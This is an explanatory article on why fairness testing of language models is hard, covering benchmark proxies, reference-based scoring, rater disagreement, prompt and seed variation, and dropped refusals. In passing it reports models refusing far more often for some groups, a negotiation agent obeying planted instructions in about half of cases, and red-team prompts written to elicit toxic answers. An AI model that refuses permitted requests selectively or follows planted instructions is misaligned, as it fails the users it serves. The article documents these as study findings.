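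The employer could bid for more women until the rates for men and women matched, but this could hide the fact that new mothers still rarely saw the job. If the grocery company is especially keen to reach new mothers, the extra job advertisements will go mostly to other women.

Dwork and Ilvento also show that a group fairness metric can fail for a much less worrying reason. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75% chance of getting into any college, while half of group A is certain to get in and the other half has a 50% chance. Each college therefore admits 75% of each group. If everyone applies to two colleges, each person in group B has a 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% chance of at least one offer. In group A, the chance is 100% for half the applicants and 75% for the rest, which averages 87.5%. The groups become unequal even though the second application brings individuals' chances closer together.

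So composition can cause real unfairness, and it can also make a metric indicate unfairness when little is wrong, but it doesn't always do either. Dwork and Ilvento identify conditions under which composition preserves fairness. They also offer a simple fix for the advertising problem, which is to choose an advertiser at random for each person and let only that advertiser decide whether to show its advertisement. The drawback is that people see fewer advertisements overall.

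A finished product can still be tested, but a business can't rely on the model developer's test results, because the developer tested the model without the business's instructions, filters and other software.

### How much of the argument survives

"Impossibility" is too strong a word for what Anthis and colleagues show. They concede that their claims "were not developed mathematically" and that a formal analysis would depend on its assumptions. They also say that new definitions of fairness, designed for general-purpose systems, might avoid the obstacles, and they leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the existing metrics in practice.

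A test result applies to a particular population, use and product, and no developer can test every combination. Anthis and colleagues still recommend testing, with evaluations that are each designed for one context.

Even so, the problem would be much less serious if bias were a stable trait of a model. Developers could then use a quick test in one setting to predict the results in all the others. Many already use short bias benchmarks this way.

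### Does a short test predict longer answers?

In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) checked whether a short benchmark predicts how models behave in more realistic tasks. They call the short benchmarks "trick tests" and the realistic ones RUTEd evaluations, for "Realistic Use and Tangible Effects". They looked at the association between gender and 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men.

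The short test gave a model an unfinished sentence such as "accountant is" and measured the probability that the next word would be one of 11 male words, such as "he", or 11 female ones. For the realistic tests, the models wrote:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation
- a profile of an imaginary person in that occupation who uses an AI product, of the kind that product designers work from
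- a short paragraph about someone in that occupation for people learning English

The models wrote each text 30 or 64 times per occupation, and the researchers classed a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male. They then calculated three scores. In the formulas, m and f are the male and female shares for an occupation, s and a are the shares that match and contradict the stereotype, and the average is over all 40 occupations.

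- Neutrality = average of |m − f|
- Skew = average of (m − f)
- Stereotype = average of (s − a)

These scores measure different things. A model that makes every character male gets 1 for neutrality (the worst possible score), 1 for skew and 0 for stereotype, because it contradicts the stereotype in half of the occupations. A model that follows the stereotype in every occupation, making every nurse a woman and every carpenter a man, gets 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype.

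If the short test worked as a proxy, it would rank the models in roughly the same order as the realistic tests. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

| Short test compared with | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

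The average is 0.12. The short test was also poor at identifying the least biased model. Among three sizes of Llama-2, the 13-billion-parameter model scored as least biased on the short test, but it was least biased in only three of the nine realistic comparisons, as many as expected from random choice. Among all the models with short-test scores, the one that scored as least biased on the short test was not the least biased in any of the nine.

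Results on one realistic test didn't predict results on another either. The correlation, averaged over the three scores, was 0.04 between stories and profiles, 0.06 between stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between profiles and exercises. The least biased model for a parent who wants stories might therefore differ from the least biased one for a teacher who wants English exercises.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were so few models. Lum and colleagues tested nine: three sizes of Llama-2, four of Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral-8x7B. They couldn't get next-word probabilities for the last two, so the comparison with the short test covered only seven. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and an observed value of 0.12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8. Random choice among seven models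 would also get none of nine picks right about a quarter of the time, if the comparisons were independent.

For skew and stereotype, the study also treated the lowest score as the least biased, even if it was negative, so a model that made every character female would have ranked as less biased than one that split them evenly. This affects the counts of correct picks for those two scores.

The study shows that nobody should assume the short test is a proxy for results on realistic tasks, but it can't rule out a relationship between the two. The realistic tasks only approximated real use, because Lum and colleagues wrote the prompts themselves and didn't measure any effect on readers. The nine models they tested are also all old now.

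### What later studies found

Later studies of newer models mostly agree with Lum and colleagues, but their designs differ, so they don't directly replicate the result. In *Do Bias Benchmarks Generalise?*, Bokkahalli Satish, Henter and Székely (2025) avoided the problem of having few models to rank. They trained three speech models to give a chosen kind of answer on a multiple-choice bias test, such as the anti-stereotypical answer, and checked whether the change carried over.

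The models scored almost perfectly on the test used for training, but the change carried over only partly to a second multiple-choice test. In longer answers, such as career advice and bedtime stories, some scores moved in the intended direction, while others didn't move or went the wrong way. In learning to give neutral answers, one model had learned to avoid the question, and it replied "None of the above" more than 70% of the time on the second test.

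*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared the status that eight newer models associate with Chilean surnames to how they treat people who have those surnames. When forced to guess, Gemini 3.6 Flash rated the probability of high status 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. But the surname made almost no difference when the model scored otherwise identical candidates for jobs, fellowships and similar opportunities. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20 and not statistically significant, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

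Here the simple test made a model look worse than its decisions were. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite in hiring. With a plain résumé-screening prompt and an instruction to avoid bias, models showed little difference between groups. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favor of Black and female applicants. Since short tests can either exaggerate bias or miss it, an evaluator can't correct their results by assuming the error always goes in one direction.

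The largest study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. One was BBQ, a multiple-choice test that includes questions such as whether a boy or a girl is better at math when the text gives no way of knowing. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This is a problem because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

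Some models also do too well on questions like these to be scored for bias. In *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gave the expected answer, "unknown", to every ambiguous question, so there were no other answers from which to calculate a bias score.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) suggests one reason why simple tests give different results from real use. A group marker is easy to detect in an artificial counterfactual pair but harder to detect in realistic text, where it is mixed in with everything else. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection scored 1 on the counterfactual pairs and 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

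Some evidence points the other way. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that earlier findings on the link between bias inside a model and bias in its behavior are mixed, with some studies finding stronger links when people steer a model by prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to researchers using different metrics for the two kinds of bias. If so, some of the low correlations may come from the measurements rather than the models.

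*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found positive correlations between pairs of similar benchmarks for gender, race and religion when the tests compared groups side by side, but few of the correlations were significant when the tests covered each group separately. Agreement between two similar benchmarks gives some confidence in that kind of benchmark, but it doesn't show which model will write a less stereotyped bedtime story for a parent.

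## Why free text cannot be marked against one correct answer

Suppose an evaluator settles on one realistic use, such as summarizing job applications for a hiring manager. The population and the task are now clear, but the evaluator still has to mark the summaries. The hospital could mark its tool because every scan had one correct label, but a three-sentence summary of a résumé has very many acceptable versions.

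If a model's summary counts as correct only when it exactly matches one chosen summary, almost every output is an error. The error rate is then close to 100% for every group, and the gap between groups is close to zero, even if the model treats them very differently. If any acceptable summary counts as correct, somebody has to decide what is acceptable, and the error rate depends on that decision. A summary is also not a yes-or-no answer, so there are no false positives or false negatives to count.

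### Scoring by resemblance

Researchers have long worked around this problem by writing one acceptable text, called a reference answer, and measuring how closely each output resembles it. The best-known way to do this comes from *ROUGE* (2004), a software package that compares machine-written summaries with human ones by counting the words and word sequences they share. Its basic formula, for sequences of N words, is

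ROUGE-N recall = (sequences in the reference that also appear in the output) ÷ (all sequences in the reference)

Suppose the reference answer is "The patient should stop taking ibuprofen and see a doctor today." It has 11 words and 10 two-word sequences. Here are the scores for two possible outputs:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient should keep taking ibuprofen and see a doctor today." | 10/11 = 91% | 8/10 = 80% |
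| "She needs to come off ibuprofen and get medical advice before tonight." | 2/11 = 18% | 1/10 = 10% |

The first output could harm the patient, yet it scores about five times as high as the second, which is a faithful paraphrase. If a model gave group A the first output and group B the second, group B would appear from the scores to have received the worse advice. Adding more reference answers would raise the paraphrase's score without lowering that of the harmful output.

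BLEU, a 2002 formula for scoring machine translation, instead measures how much of the output appears in the reference, and it has the same weakness. Later methods convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measure how close the two embeddings are. These methods handle paraphrases much better, but they can still score "stop taking ibuprofen" and "keep taking ibuprofen" as very similar.

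### The résumé experiment

Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, showed how such scores could mislead an employer. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social worker's job in the New York area, using randomly chosen traits such as age, education and hobbies. They then made four versions of each résumé, each with a name typical of a different group (white, Black, Asian or Hispanic). This produced 1,000 résumés, and the four versions of each differed only in the name and email address.

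Five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, summarized every résumé in two or three sentences. A much larger model, Llama-3-70B, wrote the reference summaries. The researchers scored the small models' summaries with ROUGE-L, a version that uses the longest series of words two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each model's average scores for the four groups were within 0.02 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. An employer relying on these scores might have chosen Llama-2-7B, which had the highest average, and reported that it treated all groups alike.

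The researchers then simulated the manager's decision. Llama-3-70B read each summary and rated the candidate from 1 to 10, and a rating of 9 or 10 counted as an interview. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, white candidates got interviews about 5 percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic candidates with the same résumés. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was less than 2 points.

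Two pairs of résumé summaries show what ROUGE can miss. Qwen2-7B wrote all four, and Zollo and colleagues call it the least fair of the five models. In the first pair, Harris and Hernandez had the same résumé, and in the second, Smith and Rodriguez did.

| | John Harris | Diego Hernandez | Betty Smith | Sofia Rodriguez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Sentiment (higher is more positive) | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
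| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 | 660 | 623 |
| Words suggesting emotional intelligence | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interview | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In both pairs, the Hispanic candidate's summary was closer to the reference, yet only the white candidate got an interview. Harris's summary called him "dedicated and compassionate" and gave two of his job titles, while Hernandez's called him only "dedicated" and left out both titles. Smith's summary named the universities where she took her degrees, which Rodriguez's left out. The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so the pairs don't show how often such differences occur.

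The simulated manager also saw the candidates' names, so its own bias could have caused the gap in interview rates. To check this, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarize the résumés without names and added the names afterwards. Interview rates then ranged from 36.4% to 38.4% across groups, a gap of 2 points, compared with 5.2 points in the main run. They conclude that most of the bias probably came from the summaries.

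With 250 résumés per group, though, 5.2 points is only 13 interviews and 2 points is only five. If the manager rated each summary once, a 5-point gap between two independent groups of that size would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Using the same résumés for every group should narrow the margin, but both models sampled their outputs at random, so a second run could produce a noticeably different gap.

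The manager was also a language model with an arbitrary cutoff, and the researchers say they weren't trying to simulate hiring realistically. An employer therefore can't use the result to predict how a human manager would behave. The experiment does show that a test based on ROUGE can miss differences in tone, length and content that might affect a decision.

When the researchers compared the models on sentiment, length and key words instead, Gemma-2-2B had smaller gaps between groups than Llama-2-7B on every measure. They chose key words such as "empathetic" and "nurturing" to suit a social worker's job, so an employer hiring accountants would need a different list. Five models are also too few to show that measures like these generally predict who gets an interview.

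### Why discrimination law has nothing to count

US discrimination law has two main doctrines. Disparate treatment means making a decision because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using an apparently neutral rule that selects groups at different rates without adequate justification. Zollo and colleagues explain that an employer can defend a disparity on business grounds, but must stop using the rule if a less discriminatory one would meet the same need.

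A disparate impact claim starts with each group's selection rate. If a model rejects applicants itself, anyone with the records can calculate that rate. Job applicants sued the software company Workday over screening tools that they said disproportionately rejected people because of race, age or disability. A federal judge let the case proceed, reasoning that the tools could be doing work that employers traditionally do.

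A summary doesn't select anybody, so it has no selection rate. The résumé experiment had no selection rates to compare until the simulated manager used the summaries to decide whom to interview. In the search for a less discriminatory tool, ROUGE scores gave the employer no reason to consider models other than Llama-2-7B, but the interview rates made Gemma-2-2B a possible alternative.

Even with interview rates, the gap might not have drawn a regulator's attention. If the rates in the main run were around 38% and 33%, their ratio was about 87%, which satisfies the 80% rule.

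An employer can at least count its own interviews, but a chatbot's developer usually has no record of what happened after people got its advice. If people ask how to negotiate a salary or whether to appeal a loan refusal, the outcome comes weeks later and depends on what they do with the advice. US federal AI policies in 2024 called for testing systems like these for discrimination, but Zollo and colleagues found no clear guidance in the policies on how to do it.

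### Equal choices, unequal explanations

Counting decisions can also miss unfairness when a model does make a choice. In October 2026, Ai2, a nonprofit AI research institute, released *FairStress*, a benchmark for this problem. It has 300 scenarios in which a model must choose between two people, such as two applicants for an engineering job or two patients who need the last unit of a scarce drug. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger, and in others the two are hard to compare. Some prompts give no information about a candidate's group, some include a name or an indirect hint, and others state the group explicitly.

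FairStress then tests whether the model keeps its choice when given an argument for the other candidate. One argument is that a senior leader has privately reviewed the files and recommended Candidate B. Others appeal to popular opinion, legal risk or supposed evidence. Each argument has a matching version for Candidate A, so an evaluator can check whether the same kind of argument works better for one group than for another. The combinations add up to more than 13 million test cases, and Ai2 also offers a smaller version with 50,000.

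To see what this adds, suppose a model picks the stronger candidate 95% of the time whether that person is Black or white. A test of choices alone would find no gap. If the senior leader's recommendation then changes the model's mind in 25% of cases when the stronger candidate is Black and 10% when the stronger candidate is white, the equal choices have hidden a gap of 15 points. (These numbers are invented.)

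Ai2 tested models from several families, including Claude, GPT, Llama, Qwen and its own Olmo. When the prompts gave no information about group membership, the models behaved almost symmetrically. The more explicit this information was, the more a model's behavior depended on which group an argument favored. The models also explained decisions involving demographic information differently.

A change of choice is easy to count because the model must still pick A or B. Explanations are free text, so comparing them again raises the problem of marking without one correct answer. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tried to isolate the explanations by fixing the decision in advance. Each prompt described a hiring, medical, credit or legal case, stated the outcome and asked the model to justify it. Five models answered 80 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each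 pair differed only in the person's group.

The main result was a significant difference on all eight measures, including length, tone and reading level. That result shows very little because the test used absolute differences. If one explanation has 100 words and the other 110, the difference counts as 10 whichever group got the longer one. Almost any change to a prompt alters the wording of the answer, so the test would find differences even if the model favored no group. Comparing two names from the same group would have shown how much the answers vary when the name changes but the group does not.

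Veldanda also reports signed differences, which show who got more. Explanations about women were 17 words longer on average than those about men and contained 1.25 more distinct reasons, as counted by software that grouped similar sentences. Explanations about Muslims contained about 1.5 fewer reasons than those about Christians. The differences by race and age were not significant.

Four of the 25 signed comparisons were significant at the 5% level, compared with about one expected by chance. The results for religion came from only eight scenarios. Nobody rated the explanations, so it isn't clear that the longer ones were more useful.

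*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found a comparable pattern in advice to users. Neither of the two models it tested refused anyone, but GPT-4 hedged more when the user was a younger man. The extra hedging could be a fault or sensible caution, and an evaluator can't count it as an error without knowing how much hedging the advice needed.

### When qualified people disagree

Experts can mark the answers instead of a formula, but they often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyzed grades that doctors gave to answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. About 82% of the variation was specific to individual cases, and neither the doctor's identity nor the grading criterion explained much. OpenAI therefore could not remove most of the disagreement just by correcting for a few unusually strict doctors or fixing a few vague criteria.

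Disagreement was more common when a conversation left out information that the doctors needed, but this explained only about 3% of the variation. Questions that doctors considered medically uncertain did not produce more disagreement than others. The study concludes that better grading criteria alone will not remove the disagreement.

If every answer had a correct grade and doctors sometimes got it wrong, more data could compensate for their errors. Suppose a model's true failure rates are 5% for one group and 10% for the other, and doctors grade 15% of answers wrongly, whether the answer is good or bad. The measured failure rates are then 18.5% and 22%, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5. By the formula used earlier for comparing two groups, detecting this smaller gap takes about 2,060 graded answers per group, instead of the 430 needed without grading errors.

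Some answers have no single correct grade. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (2024) uses the term "task indeterminacy" for tests in which some items have more than one correct response. To examine how this affects ratings, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish the set of ratings a person considers reasonable from the single rating a form makes the person choose.

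For a yes-or-no question such as "Is this answer toxic?", and leaving careless mistakes aside, their model reduces to

share answering "yes" = share who accept only "yes" + (share who accept both × chance of choosing "yes" when both seem reasonable)

Suppose raters are asked whether an answer is toxic, and 30% accept only "yes", 30% accept only "no" and 40% consider both reasonable. If everyone in the last group chooses "no", 30% of ratings are "yes" and the majority verdict is "not toxic". If they all choose "yes", 70% of ratings are "yes" and the verdict is "toxic", even though the raters hold the same opinions in both cases.

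In a subgroup performance test, this can create a false gap between groups. If undecided raters tend to choose "yes" for answers in one dialect and "no" for answers in another, the failure rates will differ even when the raters' underlying opinions are the same. Rating more answers will make the estimate of this gap more precise but will not remove it.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, adding "maybe" gives the same information if raters use it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In the example, an evaluator could then report a toxicity range of 30% to 70%. If the ranges for two groups overlap heavily, the evaluator can't tell which group got the worse answers.

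The difference also affects which automatic rater an evaluator trusts. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial language models as raters of toxicity in online comments. The model that looked best under a standard comparison with human ratings performed 34% worse than the one they chose when they allowed for several reasonable ratings.

### When the right answer depends on the group

Even when experts agree, they may think two groups need different answers. The World Health Organization's cutoff for anemia is 13 grams of hemoglobin per deciliter for men and 12 for women who aren't pregnant, so a level of 12.5 indicates anemia in a man but not in a woman who isn't pregnant. If a counterfactual pair gives this level for a man and for such a woman, a test that counts any difference between the answers as bias would mark correct answers as biased.

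An answer key could have a separate entry for each group. But some of the bias-reduction methods that Wang and colleagues examined, such as having a model revise its own answer to avoid bias, can make its answers match such a key less closely.

The standard answer can also change. For years, many US laboratories used an equation that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood result. In 2021, a task force of US kidney specialists recommended a new equation that doesn't use race. A model that adjusted for race would have matched the standard answer before the change and contradicted it afterwards.

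In other cases, people agree on the facts but disagree about what fairness requires. Ai2 designed FairStress around "symmetric fairness", which means that a model should defend a well-supported decision equally firmly no matter which group would benefit from changing it. Ai2 acknowledges that an equity-based approach might treat past discrimination as a reason to favor a minority candidate.

One argument in FairStress is that people from a candidate's group have historically been overlooked. This is true of only some groups, so a model could reasonably respond differently to the two versions of the argument. The difference would count against the model under symmetric fairness when one candidate is clearly stronger, but it might not under an equity-based standard.

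### Checking the facts inside an answer

A long answer usually contains facts that an evaluator can check, even if the answer as a whole has no single correct version. For some tasks, checkable correctness is nearly all that matters. A math solution can lead to one correct number, and a program either passes its tests or doesn't, so an evaluator can compare error rates between groups of users much as the hospital did.

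People also agree fairly well about narrow factual questions. *FACTUM* (2026), a study of false citations in long answers, asked two people to make 100 narrow judgments about whether sources supported the model's statements. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.71. Kappa adjusts for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

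A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement were 50%, a kappa of 0.71 would mean the two people agreed on about 86% of the judgments. A language model doing the same task agreed with the human judgments almost as closely, with an average kappa of 0.68.

So a subgroup performance test can include factual accuracy, but checking accuracy does little to detect what an answer leaves out. If every statement in the summaries for John Harris and Diego Hernandez were true, both summaries would get a perfect score, even though Hernandez's lacks the job titles and the word "compassionate".

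Measuring error rates can favor short answers. Suppose a model gives one user ten useful statements, one of them false, and gives another user four statements, all true. The second answer has an error rate of 0%, against 10% for the first, but it may be much less helpful. To find this difference, an evaluator has to compare which claims each answer contains as well as whether they are true.

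## How prompts, settings and refusals change the result

After choosing one use for a model, a set of groups and a scorer, an evaluator still has to write the prompts, pick a temperature, and decide how often to run each prompt and what to do with refusals. Each choice can change which group gets the worst result, and even whether the model passes.

### One model, four kinds of prompt

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, a paper about flaws in fairness testing, ran a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through the same test in many versions. Every prompt described a man or woman who was Christian or Muslim and worked, or wanted to work, as a CEO, nurse, engineer or teacher. The prompts came from four families:

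- a short professional profile of a job applicant
- a story about the person at work
- five bullet points about a workplace incident
- a hiring memo that assesses the person for the job

The researchers wrote five paraphrases for each family. They used two sampling settings: a temperature of 0.2, and a temperature of 0.7 with a looser cutoff for unlikely tokens. They ran each prompt five times per setting, each time with a different seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. That makes 4 groups × 4 occupations × 4 families × 5 paraphrases × 2 settings × 5 seeds = 3,200 outputs.

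The scorer looked for 12 words that can signal a stereotype, such as "submissive", "aggressive", "emotional" and "quiet". The audit flagged a group if more than 5% of its outputs contained at least one of them.

| Outputs with a listed word | Christian men | Muslim men | Christian women | Muslim women | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant profile | 6.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.5% | 6.0 points |
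| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% | 9.5 points |
| Workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 11.5 points |
| Hiring memo | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 3.5 points |
| All families | 8.0% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 5.1 points |

All four groups were above the 5% line in the stories, but none were in the hiring memos. An evaluator who used only one kind of text would therefore report a problem with either every group or none.

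Averaging over the families hides much of this. The largest gap in the bottom row is 5.1 points, less than half the gap for workplace incidents. Differences in opposite directions also partly cancel. Christian men's rate is 5 points higher than Muslim men's in the profiles and 9 points lower in the incidents, but the overall difference is 2.4 points.

The average also weights each family as a quarter of the prompts, which is unlikely to match any real product. If 90% of a product's prompts asked for memos and 10% for stories, the rate for Muslim men would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 23% = 5.9%, which crosses the line.

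The 5% line measures how often certain words appear and doesn't compare groups, so a story set in a quiet hospital ward would count against the model whoever the main character was. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that patterns like these reflect the writing task in each family. But a 5-point tolerance for the largest gap between groups would also give inconsistent results, since the memos would pass and the other three families would fail.

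Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Each family's rate for a group comes from 200 outputs, generated from only 20 distinct prompts. The 4% rate for Muslim men in the memos is based on eight outputs, and even if all 200 were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 8%. The difference between stories and memos is much too large to be due to chance.

The result also depended on the occupation. For CEOs, 12% of outputs about Muslim men contained a listed word, compared with 3% of those about Christian men. For nurses, the difference was reversed, at 5.5% for Muslim men and 15% for Christian men.

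In May 2026, the same researchers asked a Mistral model to guess which of two people was a top manager and which was an assistant, though nothing in the prompt settled the question. In one version, Elena liked birdwatching and Philippe didn't like traveling. The model chose Elena in 50% of runs and Philippe in 26% at the lower temperature, and Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28% at the higher one. The other answers were ambiguous. These percentages are rough, because there were only 50 runs at each temperature. The model's explanations were clearly unreliable, since one treated birdwatching as a local hobby and another said it often requires travel.

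### How the tester signals a person's group

The Qwen prompts stated each person's sex and religion outright, which real users rarely do. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling that a user is Black or white: a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation and an explicit label. It tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models with 14.8 million prompts asking for health, salary or legal advice.

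That gave nine combinations of model and type of advice. In eight of them, at least two cues produced racial gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An evaluator who used only one cue would have found a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues showed 32% of the time.

Part of the reason is that the models often didn't infer race from the cues. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99% of the users with an explicit "Black" label, but only about 10% of those who wrote in African American English and fewer than 1% of those with an earlier conversation. The cues also change other features of a prompt, such as its length and reading level, so what looks like a response to race may partly be a response to style.

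### Adversarial questions, conversations and user settings

Zollo and colleagues, who ran the résumé experiment described earlier, ran three more experiments on models that are now old. The first was about red-teaming, in which testers often use one language model to write hostile questions for another. The researchers had seven models write 1,000 questions each, put the questions to four chatbots with women as the target group, and used an automatic detector to count toxic answers.

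Llama3-8B looked like the worst of the four chatbots across all seven sets of questions, but the best on the set written by Mistral-7B. A company that happened to use only Mistral-7B to write its questions could therefore have chosen the worst chatbot to release. Zollo and colleagues suggest using several red-teaming methods together.

The second experiment tested whether results from single questions hold in longer conversations by placing one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school math or health before a hostile question about gay people. Gemma-2-2B gave toxic answers more often than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came alone, but less often when it followed the ordinary exchanges.

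However, the conversations were artificial, because Gemma-2-9B had written the earlier answers for both models and the smaller model was continuing from answers it had not written. The experiment shows that a ranking from single questions can fail in conversation, but not how often this happens with real users.

The last experiment used Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator. Users can change its guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows the prompt. The researchers requested pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women and used a classifier to score how sexualized the pictures were. At a guidance scale of 3, the groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, Latina women scored far higher than the others, whose scores barely changed. A developer who tested only the lowest setting would have missed this gap.

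Temperature is the closest equivalent for a text model, and in the Qwen audit its effect differed between the two tasks. Raising it increased the rate of listed words for Muslim men from 17% to 29% in the stories but lowered it from 18% to 8% in the workplace incidents. An evaluator can't assume that a higher temperature will always produce more listed words.

### Variation between repeated runs

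Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make a model's answers repeatable. *MARO* (2026) summarizes earlier evidence that outputs vary even at settings meant to keep them the same, and that this variation can change how models rank.

Vladimirova and colleagues also repeated a smaller version of their audit with five seeds. The rate for the worst-off group ranged from 9.4% to 12.5%. Each group had only 32 outputs per seed, so this range is the difference between three flagged outputs and four.

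Tonneau and colleagues measured how much GPT-5.2's answers varied on a larger sample. They ran 150 prompts five times for each type of advice and each version of the cue, including one with no cue. The table gives the largest standard deviation between runs and the range of average answers across the cues.

| GPT-5.2's answers | Largest variation between runs | Range across cues |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, see a doctor" | 1.3 points | 72.1% to 92.3% |
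| "Yes, this is illegal" | 2.1 points | 27.0% to 38.3% |
| Suggested salary | $676 | $81,700 to $93,600 |

Random variation therefore can't explain the differences between cues, but it could easily hide a difference between races. In the study's regressions, which held reading level and the model's prediction of race constant, changing the signalled race from white to Black moved GPT-5.2's answers by only about 1 percentage point on the health and legal questions and $238 on salary. The full study used enough prompts to detect effects this small, but 150 prompts would be too few.

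Individual answers can also vary between runs even when the average is stable. In *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* (Ma, Xue and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT-5.5 read the records of patients awaiting knee replacements and listed cost issues for their doctors to discuss with them. The researchers ran it three times for each of 24 patients. Of the 180 issues that experts had said the lists needed to include, only 126 (70%) appeared in all three runs. With a single run, some patients' lists would have missed an issue that another run would have included.

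Small groups make the problem worse. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that bargain for users, ran Qwen3.5-9B with three seeds. The model's overall success rate stayed at 29% to 30%, but the rate at which it obeyed planted instructions, measured on fewer cases, was 57%, 46% and 47%. Results for an intersectional cell with few cases could vary just as much, so a single run may show a false gap or hide a real one.

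With enough data, some bias estimates are stable. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) estimated nine possible biases in a hiring task, using three sets of wording with about 1,336 inputs each. Across the sets, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points, and none changed direction. However, the same procedure produced all three sets, so they probably differed less than prompts written in different formats, such as a story and a memo.

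### When refusals disappear from the data

A refusal has no content to score, so evaluators often drop it as missing data. This can hide a gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups ask a chatbot the same health questions. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 882 | 720 |
| Bad answers | 98 | 80 |
| Refusals | 20 | 200 |
| Good answers ÷ questions answered | 90% | 90% |
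| Good answers ÷ all questions | 88% | 72% |

The groups look equal if the evaluator drops the refusals, but there is a gap of 16 points if the evaluator keeps them. Dropping refusals could even make the model look better for group B than for group A. If the model refused mainly group B's hardest questions, it might answer 760 of the remaining 800 well. It would then score 95% for group B, although only 76% of the group got a good answer.

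Researchers call this pattern selective refusal, and it can nearly remove a group from a dataset. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B played women answering a survey about abortion. It refused to answer for 61.2% of the characters who hadn't finished high school, compared with 4.2% of those with some college education. The overall refusal rate was only about 9%, so a researcher who saw just that figure might not have worried about it.

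Tests also shouldn't count every refusal as a failure, because sometimes the model should refuse. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, gave three models 800 requests for demeaning text, with the target chosen from 41 groups. All three refused more often when the target was Jews or Muslims than when it was Christians, atheists or Taoists. In this test, the groups with fewer refusals got less protection. GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. The researchers ran the experiment only once.

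They also separated full refusals from partial ones, in which the model does what the user asked but adds a warning. Their automatic classifier recognized full refusals reliably but often mistook full compliance for partial refusal. Counting both kinds of refusal could therefore give a different result from counting only full ones.

Keyword rules can mislabel ordinary text as a refusal. The Qwen audit counted any output containing "sorry" or "I can't" as a refusal. It flagged only two of 3,200 outputs, both in stories where a character may have been apologizing.

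The way a test signals the user's group can also change how often a model refuses. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive topics. The models refused more often when a user said he was Black, but almost never when the instruction was in African American English. The researchers wrote the dialect version themselves with a language model's help, and it changed only one sentence of the prompt, so real speakers might get different results.

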